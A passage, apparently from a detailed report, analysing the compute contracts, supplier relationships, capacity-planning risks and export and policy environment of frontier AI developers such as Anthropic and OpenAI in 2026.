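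| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda lacks a building in time |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Over $20 billion expected | From 2027 | Only after a serious breach by AMD |

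Anthropic can run its models on four families of chips, which gives it more alternatives than most customers have. But a little over half of the money in the table is for TPUs, which Google designs, so Anthropic depends heavily on one rival's chip even when it leases the equipment from Broadcom.

### How much Anthropic must pay regardless

In a confidential draft of its prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade (CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*). It said that it either couldn't cancel about 80% of that spending or had to pay it regardless of use. Many summaries of these contracts mention only that Anthropic can't cancel about 80% of them.

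The amounts in the report show how Anthropic arrived at that share. It had promised $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31.4 billion to Microsoft and $161.2 billion in Broadcom leases. These add up to $413.7 billion, or 79.9% of the $518 billion total. The remainder was up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX, most of which Anthropic could cancel at short notice, and more than $20 billion for AMD.

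The Information's total of $517 billion is almost the same only by coincidence. It includes smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Riot Platforms, and nobody has published an 80% figure for it.

Anthropic's total has since grown to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), a note by the small investment firm AdValorem, says that about $213.8 billion of the slightly earlier total of $895.4 billion either can be terminated by the parties or depends on unmet conditions. The remaining 76% or so is firm, so the old figure is still a fair approximation.

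Anthropic's contract with Amazon commits it to spend $110 billion with AWS by April 2036, regardless of use. If it spends only $80 billion, it still owes Amazon the other $30 billion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time.

A firm commitment doesn't guarantee that the compute will arrive. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, Anthropic warns in its filing that some partners may not be able to raise the money to buy chips. Anthropic usually doesn't pay for capacity it never gets, but it would have to replace that capacity on the short-term market, where it already pays much more.

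### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon will also lend Anthropic up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches certain levels of computing capacity.

Amazon got very few formal powers for this money. Its shares in Anthropic carry no votes, the agreement caps its stake at 12%, and it can't send even an observer to board meetings. Court papers showed in 2025 that Google held 14% of Anthropic, also with no votes or board seats.

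Both companies also have influence over Anthropic because they sell its models. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. A cloud company could hurt Anthropic by promoting its own model instead, even if it left the supply of chips unchanged.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that they could curtail, reprice or terminate its access to compute. Their shares in Anthropic reduce this danger only a little. For example, if a backer with a 12% stake took a customer worth $1 billion in profit from Anthropic, it would gain $1 billion and lose only $120 million through its stake.

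In response, Anthropic has started Anthropic Direct, a programme in which other companies provide land and power for data centres and run them day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. UA.News describes it as a way to depend less on suppliers that compete with Anthropic. The programme would reduce Anthropic's dependence on the big clouds, but not on Google's chip designs as long as most of the equipment is TPUs.

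Anthropic's share sale in November also strengthened its bargaining position. Anthropic and existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public, and Anthropic sold another $26 billion privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic has said the money could give it more freedom in choosing equipment and lenders. Yet almost a quarter of the total came from companies that supply it or make chips for its suppliers.

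### Broadcom's credit and its price

Broadcom is unusual because it supports Anthropic without selling a rival model. In October a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. UA.News puts Broadcom's largest possible loss at about $43 billion.

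Under an agreement from March, Anthropic can also cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic does not meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert at 85% of the market price. A $1 billion note would then convert into shares worth about $1.18 billion.

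Anthropic gets capacity without paying cash upfront, and Broadcom gets better terms if Anthropic's business goes badly. Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson thinks Broadcom needs such deals to compete with Nvidia, which also backs its customers. But Broadcom still bears a risk, because extra Anthropic shares are poor compensation if Anthropic is failing.

### Renting from SpaceX

In spring 2026, Anthropic was rationing its customers' usage and SpaceX had spare computing capacity. SpaceX was also about to sell shares, and a large contract with a fast-growing customer must have made its prospectus more attractive. Both companies therefore had reason to agree quickly, even though SpaceX sells Grok, a competing model.

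Anthropic's first compute agreements with SpaceX were worth up to about $45 billion over three years. Later additions raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion, with Anthropic paying about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the prospectus, in which Anthropic says it expects full delivery in December 2026. The monthly payment is about twice Anthropic's average monthly spending on all compute in the first half of the year.

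Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that expire in January and March 2027. At the full rate, Anthropic would owe around $9.3 billion for those 90 days, less than a tenth of the headline amount. Anthropic can drop the capacity if demand falls or cheaper TPUs become available, and SpaceX can take it back for Grok or offer it to a customer who pays more.

The short notice period favours whichever side has the better alternative at the time, which would be Anthropic in a chip glut and SpaceX in a shortage. In a shortage, SpaceX could ask for a higher price because Anthropic couldn't replace so many chips in three months. SpaceX's own chip leases last about five years, so it could have to keep paying for the chips after Anthropic leaves.

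### What competition authorities found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff reported that the cloud companies had received equity, revenue shares and some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their backers' cloud services.

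The staff's three main concerns were that other developers might find it harder to get compute and skilled engineers, that the partners might find it harder to switch to another cloud, and that the cloud companies could see sensitive technical and business information that their competitors couldn't. These were possible effects, and the staff didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law.

The worry about switching now looks weaker, at least for these two developers, since both buy from many more suppliers than before. Other developers' access to compute looks like a greater concern, because Google and Amazon have promised 11 gigawatts to Anthropic alone while memory and advanced wafers are scarce, and a young developer cannot offer them a comparable order.

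Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether these partnerships amounted to mergers. It decided in 2024 that it couldn't review Amazon's or Google's partnership with Anthropic under its merger rules, and concluded that Google hadn't gained material influence over the company. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control it. One of its reasons was that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for compute. The European Commission had also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft didn't have lasting control of OpenAI.

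In its case against Google's search business, the US Department of Justice proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that this would hurt it and help larger competitors. In March 2025 the department dropped the idea and proposed instead that Google give advance notice of new investments. Anthropic evidently valued Google's support more than the independence a sale would have given it.

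All of these reviews ended before Anthropic signed most of its current contracts. They also used a legal test of control, and a supplier can affect a developer's costs and plans without meeting that test.

### Whether backers control developers through compute

The best evidence for such control comes from OpenAI's early years. Microsoft's exclusivity limited how fast OpenAI could grow in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI needed permission to get more compute from other suppliers.

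Microsoft also had great influence over OpenAI's leadership for a few days in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Nadella said in an interview that Microsoft had the people, the compute and the data to carry on without OpenAI: "We are below them, above them, around them." The board soon brought Altman back.

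Microsoft's compute made its offer credible because researchers who moved there could have continued their work. But the employees' loyalty to Altman and their wish to protect the value of their shares probably mattered more. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat on the new board and gave it up in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership.

The evidence since then mostly contradicts the claim. OpenAI escaped a series of restrictions even though Microsoft owned more than a quarter of it. At Anthropic, the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. Amazon and Google each own Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion but can't outvote the founders or the trust.

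Suppliers constrain which chips developers use, what they pay and where they sell. This gives suppliers considerable commercial power, but it's much narrower than control over what developers build.

### Whether developers have power over their suppliers

Some suppliers now depend on one or two developers for much of their expected growth. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's order backlog, and Anthropic for about half of the capacity that Broadcom expects to sell through early 2028. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and was waiting for another $6 billion, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). Around 70% of Microsoft's AI business still depends entirely on OpenAI, according to the title of Corden (2026).

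The 70% refers only to Microsoft's AI business. Microsoft's total revenue was already $281.7 billion the year before, so OpenAI accounts for less than a tenth of the total. Losing OpenAI would hurt Microsoft, but Microsoft would easily survive. Oracle is more exposed because it has borrowed heavily to serve OpenAI and has far less other business.

A supplier's dependence on a developer matters in a negotiation only if the developer can use it to win concessions. AMD's warrants are the clearest example, because AMD was far behind Nvidia and wanted a famous customer. Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic is another, because a seller with many creditworthy buyers waiting wouldn't need to offer one.

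Nvidia fits the claim less well, because it can sell every chip it makes and received near-exclusivity in Ohio in return for its guarantee. TSMC has even less reason to fear losing a customer. Anthropic's $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter also shows how little bargaining power a developer has when it needs chips immediately.

Developers therefore have the most power over suppliers that have borrowed or built for them and would struggle to find another customer. Amazon's Rainier campus is an intermediate case. It runs on Trainium chips, which few other companies use on a large scale, so Anthropic could press for a lower price if it were free to leave, but the $110 billion minimum prevents that until 2036.

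If demand collapsed, this balance would change. The contracts would still be legally binding, but suppliers couldn't collect $100 billion from a developer that didn't have it. The developer might persuade them to accept lower rent, because they would lose more money by emptying a campus.

### Safety and release decisions

The published accounts of Anthropic's contracts describe no case in which a supplier used compute to speed up, block or change a release. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic is independent of its suppliers, since most of these contracts are confidential and pressure in a private meeting leaves no public record.

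The nearest known case involves Microsoft and OpenAI, which had a joint board to review the safety of major releases. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that the tests had happened. Microsoft had acquired its licence to OpenAI's models partly by paying for OpenAI's compute, so OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for compute indirectly affected a release. But there is no sign that Microsoft threatened to withhold capacity.

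A shortage of compute can also affect safety work inside a developer. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very capable AI. Fortune reported the following year that the team had never received that much. OpenAI itself decided how to divide its compute, though more chips would have made that decision easier.

Long contracts give developers a more direct incentive not to pause a release out of caution, even if nobody pressures them. A developer that pauses for several months still owes its minimum payments, and for Anthropic a fall in revenue could also trigger the higher rate on Broadcom's notes. On $10 billion of notes, the additional four percentage points would cost $400 million a year.

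Developers have sometimes accepted the expense of delay. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 while it owed its suppliers enormous sums, and Anthropic delayed a powerful model over security concerns. After Anthropic's share sale, its CEO, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic had just taken suppliers' money, and the worth of the promise will depend on what the company does when a delay is costly.

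Developers may face more pressure from each other than from their backers. Zvi reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to act together. A developer in that position would have reason to hurry even if it owned every chip it used.

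## How much capacity to commit to

A developer has to order most of its capacity one to several years before customers use it, and nobody can reliably forecast an AI company's revenue that far ahead. In December 2025, Dario Amodei thought Anthropic's 2026 revenue could be anywhere from $20 billion to $50 billion, according to TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem*. Revenue will probably exceed even the top of that range. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months, and if it merely keeps up October's pace, the year's total will be about $53 billion.

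### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose a developer with $10 billion of annual revenue expects that to reach $100 billion in two years. It commits to $60 billion a year of compute, enough to support $100 billion of revenue and do the research that goes with it. If revenue reaches only $50 billion, the compute bill exceeds it by $10 billion a year. If customers would have paid $200 billion, the developer can meet only half of that demand.

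The next table compares this commitment with commitments half and twice its size. It shows annual revenue minus the cost of compute, leaving out all other costs.

| Annual commitment | Demand of $50 billion | Demand of $100 billion | Demand of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | +$20 billion | +$20 billion | +$20 billion |
| $60 billion | −$10 billion | +$40 billion | +$40 billion |
| $120 billion | −$70 billion | −$20 billion | +$80 billion |

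If the three levels of demand are equally likely, the $60 billion commitment earns the most on average, about $23 billion a year. The smallest commitment earns $20 billion and the largest loses about $3 billion. Capacity for one more dollar of revenue costs 60 cents, so it is worth ordering only if the chance of selling it is above 60%. The chance that demand reaches $100 billion is two in three, but the chance that it reaches $200 billion is only one in three. If the same capacity cost 30 cents, the largest commitment would earn the most, so a developer with good margins can justify ordering more.

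However, averages don't account for the risk of bankruptcy. A developer that turns away customers will still be in business next year, but one that loses $70 billion a year may not be, which is a reason to order less than the average would imply. Competition is a reason to order more, because customers who can't get service may move to a rival and stay there.

### How contract terms change the result

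The length of the contract determines how long a mistake lasts. The commitment of $60 billion a year comes to $300 billion over five years. If demand stays at $50 billion a year, the developer loses $50 billion in total. If demand is only a year late, the developer loses $10 billion in the first year and, provided it has enough cash to get through that year, earns $40 billion in each of the next four. A one-year contract would limit the loss to $10 billion, but the developer would have to renew at the market price.

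A right to cancel is very valuable when demand is lower than expected. If the developer can give up half its capacity on 90 days' notice, and gives notice on the first day, it pays $15 billion for the first quarter and $7.5 billion for each of the next three. The total is $37.5 billion, so the $10 billion loss becomes a gain of $12.5 billion. In return, suppliers will usually want a higher price or the same right for themselves.

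Reselling the spare half works nearly as well if the developer can recover 70% of its cost, which would leave it with a gain of $11 billion. At 30%, it would lose $1 billion. But other companies are likely to be selling at the same time. At a recent event where companies traded GPU contracts in person, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？傳輝達晶片租金暴跌40％* (2026). Some AI companies were trying to transfer capacity they had already contracted for.

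None of these terms helps if demand reaches $200 billion. The developer then has to find more compute at short notice, and the additional sales would justify paying up to $100 billion for capacity that normally costs $60 billion. OpenAI had to buy expensive compute at short notice in 2025, when demand for ChatGPT and its API exceeded its forecasts. Its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, against a target of 46%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026).

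### Why Anthropic bought cautiously

Amodei explained Anthropic's policy in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its recent sales extrapolated to a full year) was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To be ready, Anthropic would have had to order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, no hedge could keep the company from going bankrupt.

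The interviewer thought this was inconsistent, because Amodei expected AI systems with the abilities of "a country of geniuses" within about one to three years, and such systems ought to be worth trillions of dollars. Amodei replied that he was much surer of the technology than of how quickly businesses would pay for it. He said the revenue might take another year or two, or possibly five, and being wrong by even one year could ruin the company. When the interviewer suggested using the spare chips for AI research, Amodei said that research gains less from each additional dollar once a developer is spending tens of billions.

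Amodei also described a simplified example in which a developer spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it to serve customers who pay $150 billion, making a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, the developer has more chips for research but may lose money. If demand is higher, it moves chips from research to customers and earns more, so in this model an unusually large profit is a sign that the developer ordered too little compute.

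The model's developer earns $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute. Anthropic earned $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and $1.70 in the third, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Both figures suggest that Anthropic had ordered too little, though less so in the third quarter. (Amodei's numbers are only illustrative, and Anthropic spends a much smaller share of its compute on customers than his example does.)

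Demand grew far faster than Anthropic had planned. In May, Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but had more than tripled in the first quarter, a rate of about 80-fold a year. He didn't expect that pace to last, and growth has since slowed. Still, Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts annualised revenue at $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month. Two more months like that would bring it to about $100 billion, the figure Amodei had been unwilling to rely on.

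Because of Amodei's caution, Anthropic rationed its customers' usage in the spring and later bought expensive short-term compute. But it never came close to running out of money, and the policy was meant to accept a compute shortage in order to reduce that risk. Amodei had said in February that Anthropic's orders would not cover a full tenfold increase. He also said that some other companies, which he didn't name, "have not written down the spreadsheet", but a chief executive has good reason to present his own company as the careful one.

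Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Krishna Rao, the company's finance chief, called the April deal for Google's TPUs part of "our disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026).

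Anthropic is now in much the same position as the developer in the example. It had committed $900.9 billion by November, including leases, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages a little over $100 billion a year, more than its annualised revenue in October but about half of the $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue it is aiming for in 2028.

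### OpenAI's larger plans

OpenAI committed to far more capacity at an earlier stage. In 2025 Altman said the company would spend $1.4 trillion to develop 30 gigawatts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI signs $12.9 billion computing deal with Nvidia challenger Cerebras* (2026). Totals published in 2026 were lower but rose through the year. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) compares two of them, and 杨's *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026) gives a third, from a report by The Information.

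| Total | Date of the estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | 2025 | Development of 30 gigawatts |
| About $600 billion | February 2026 | OpenAI's target for compute spending to 2030 |
| $665 billion | February 2026 | Training and running models to 2030 |
| About $750 billion | Earlier in 2026 | Cost of compute agreements to 2030 |
| $856 billion | July 2026 | Compute and infrastructure spending to 2030 |

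The $1.4 trillion is about $47 billion per gigawatt, roughly the price of a complete site, so it probably includes construction that landlords and cloud companies pay for first and recover from OpenAI over many years. The lower totals stop at 2030, so they leave out most of the rent on a 20-year lease that starts in 2028. The two figures alone therefore don't show whether OpenAI cut its plan from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion.

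The increase from $600 billion to $856 billion is more likely to be a real change, because both are OpenAI's own forecasts for the same period. The later one also includes infrastructure, however, which may explain part of the difference. The $750 billion covers agreements, some of which may depend on future conditions. (Nvidia's estimate of $600 billion is something else again, since it covers Nvidia's sales for OpenAI's use.)

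Amodei estimated in February that a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that price, $856 billion over five years would pay for an average of 11 to 17 gigawatts. OpenAI will have less than that at first and would need more by 2030.

OpenAI doesn't expect its revenue to cover this. In the July presentation, it forecast revenue of $840 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026). It expected to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure and $262 billion on everything else, leaving a shortfall, or cash burn, of $278 billion. That was less than the $305 billion it had forecast in May, but more than the $179 billion total of the yearly figures it gave investors in February.

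OpenAI has raised its forecast for 2026 cash burn every time it has updated it. The forecast was about $8 billion in early 2025, $17 billion that autumn and $25 billion in February 2026. By December it was $45 billion, with another $40 billion to follow in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The two-year total has barely changed since February, rising from $82 billion to $85 billion, but only because OpenAI now expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027 instead of $62 billion.

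OpenAI can afford a bad year because it had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September and is raising more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But in July it forecast that the money it raised in March would run out by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026).

### The case that the industry is overbuilding

OpenAI's cash burn is one of the main arguments against committing to very large capacity. It shows that a leading developer is buying compute faster than its customers pay for it. But a fast-growing company has to pay for much of its capacity before the sales arrive, so the cash burn doesn't show that the compute will go unused.

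Slow adoption would be a bigger problem. Observer's opinion piece *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) says that many of the businesses its writer works with use a handful of agents for basic tasks that older models can already do. It says Anthropic's revenue forecast is probably realistic but may take longer to come true. This is one adviser's impression. However, Anthropic had 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year by the end of September, up from just over 1,500 nine months earlier.

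Prices are also falling quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites data from the research firm Morningstar showing that the price of processing text has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April.

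But Morningstar's Malik Ahmed Khan says usage is growing so fast that even a 90% price cut wouldn't reduce total spending on AI. Customers also still pay for quality, since Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on Vercel.

Short chip lives make it riskier to build early. Accelerators lose value much faster than unused fibre does, so an owner can't simply wait for demand to catch up.

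The newest evidence comes from the rental market. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". An executive at one AI company said that rates for multiyear rentals of some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs the AI company Featherless AI, signed three- to five-year leases at up to 20% below October's average.

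Other measures fell less. The hourly rent for Nvidia's B200 chip fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, and Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that the B300's fell about 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19. Part of the surplus came from a new US export rule that left data centres abroad with chips meant for Chinese customers. 凤凰网's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) also lists higher financing costs and construction delays as causes. A developer whose building is late needs fewer chips now, even if its customers want more compute than ever.

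### The case that the industry is underbuilding

The best argument on this side is revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI both grew by about 50% in the third quarter alone.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Annualised revenue in October | $81 billion | About $50 billion |
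| Forecast | $190–200 billion in 2028 | $105 billion in 2027 |

Anthropic's quarterly figures are the most reliable because they come from its share prospectus. OpenAI's come from people who have seen its accounts or presentations. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives the $50 billion figure that OpenAI told investors in October and a forecast of $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios had already reported nearly $70 billion in September, which is hard to reconcile with a quarterly figure of about $10 billion.

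Annualised revenue is also calculated as if customers will keep spending at the latest rate, and some of Anthropic's may not. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including rival developers that trained their models on Claude's answers.

The rationing in spring and the high rents for old chips also suggest that chips are not in surplus. In mid-November, Nvidia's Colette Kress said that rents for the B300 had risen by more than 60% since its introduction, Observer reported, so a 7% fall reverses only a small part of the increase. Over much the same period, token prices had dropped by nearly 60% since May. Each chip now produces many more tokens, so cheaper tokens don't by themselves mean that there are too many chips.

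Musk confirmed that SpaceX had cut its rents for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, but said that rents for the large clusters used in training were still rising. SpaceX rents out such clusters, so he has a financial interest in that claim. If he is right, there is a glut of chips rented in small groups, but frontier developers still face a shortage.

### What each side predicts for 2027 and 2028

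If the industry is overbuilding, rents for large clusters should fall too, and more developers should try to resell capacity. Anthropic would have a strong reason to use its right to leave SpaceX in early 2027. OpenAI would miss its revenue forecast of $105 billion. If its revenue only doubled to $70 billion, most of the $35 billion shortfall would add to its cash burn, because it can't quickly reduce its compute bill.

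If the industry is underbuilding, other users should take up the chips meant for China within a few months, and rents should recover. Developers would ration customers' usage again and keep buying short-term compute. Anthropic would keep the SpaceX capacity, possibly at a higher price.

The argument that developers will build too little looks somewhat stronger for 2027. Memory makers have sold most of what they can produce, so the industry can't build much faster than it plans to, and revenue is still growing by about 50% a quarter. A serious glut in 2027 would probably require growth to slow sharply.

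Overbuilding is a greater danger in 2028, when new chip plants and the first Ohio buildings are due to open. Amodei roughly estimated that the industry would build 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027 and perhaps 100 in 2028. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, the 2028 capacity alone would cost $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue target for that year would cover at most a fifth of that cost. Suppliers may be unable to make that many chips, which would limit overbuilding. But developers have to place most of their orders for 2028 by the middle of 2027, before they know whether that year's revenue has met their forecasts.

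## Export licences, state support and sovereign investors

A developer with the money, the contract and the site may still need a government's permission to install the chips. The United States has the most say, because the leading accelerators come from American companies or depend on American technology. In 2026 it made chips easier to get in the United Arab Emirates, whose state funds are in talks to invest in OpenAI, and harder for Chinese developers to get.

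### Why states treat compute as strategic

A state can withhold compute more easily than the other inputs to AI. Researchers can emigrate and anyone can copy a published algorithm, but accelerators are physical goods from a few suppliers, and a country that loses access to them would need many years to build its own supply.

The official American reasons for restricting access to advanced chips are mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, warns in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that rivals could train models that help develop weapons or spy through computer networks. Governments also want the business that AI brings and worry about relying on foreign data centres for important services.

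US export controls apply to chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or tools. But controlling a chip's export does not always control who uses it, since a Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its newest rule to close that gap.

### The export rules in force in December 2026

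The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid a controversy over Megaspeed, a customer suspected of diverting chips to China. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters already needed licences for about 40 countries, and for companies based in China wherever they operated. The table shows the main requirements for advanced accelerators in early December.

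| Destination or user | Licence needed | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| China and companies based there, wherever they operate | Yes | None, though the US has approved some older chips |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, since 19 November | Companies with a US headquarters or parent, if the exporter files reports |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Government agencies, eight US companies and, until April 2027, two Emirati ones |
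| Any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Yes, since 19 November | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops |

TPP, or total processing performance, is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, close to the 750 reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. A cluster of 760 H100s would draw about one megawatt at Colossus 1's 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. Almost any cluster useful for training a large model is bigger than that.

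An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing across several sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS will judge each application separately, so some of this business may continue.

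The rule benefits American developers somewhat, at least for now, because it helped to lower accelerator rental prices in November, but data-centre operators outside the United States that rent to them will have more paperwork. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that if a foreign data-centre operator cannot or will not disclose enough about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use.

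### Subsidies, shares and permits

States can also pay for capacity. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support American chip plants and created a tax credit for building them. In August 2025 the US government turned part of this support into a stake in Intel, buying 433.3 million new shares, about 10% of the company, at $20.47 each. The $8.9 billion came from grants already awarded but not yet paid, so Intel got little money beyond what it had been promised.

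The US government's stake in Intel carries no board seat, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received warrants for another 5% of Intel, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business. The warrants make selling the foundry more expensive and help keep a possible rival to TSMC under American ownership. They don't bring the foundry customers, which Intel needs more. Musk's Terafab may become a customer, since it is expected to use Intel's 14A process.

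Speeding up permits costs the government much less. A presidential order of July 2025 told federal agencies to review data centres that need more than 100 megawatts faster and to make federal land available for them. But state regulators, utilities and local residents cause much of the delay, and the order doesn't bind them. Other countries have similar powers over data centres. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

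### The dispute over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted banks, investors and perhaps government to help pay for its chips. She described a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper and let developers borrow a larger share of the chips' price.

A government guarantee would greatly reduce both the interest on a site's debt and the amount its owner has to put in. If the guarantee persuaded lenders to cover 90% of the cost of a $50 billion site instead of 70%, the owner would need to put in $5 billion instead of $15 billion. Taxpayers would bear the loss if the project failed, while OpenAI's shareholders would keep most of the gain if it succeeded.

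Friar withdrew the remark within hours, saying that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

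OpenAI had asked for other kinds of help, however. In a letter to the White House dated 27 October, it proposed extending the chip-plant tax credit to AI data centres and servers, and suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment. Altman also said the company had discussed loan guarantees for chip plants. None of this would have guaranteed OpenAI's own debts, so it is consistent with his denial, but cheaper plants and transformers would still have lowered the company's costs.

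Altman thought governments might reasonably build and own a reserve of computing power, provided they also kept the profits. This condition answers the complaint about who profits, but a government that buys accelerators still runs the risk, as any owner does, that the chips will lose value quickly.

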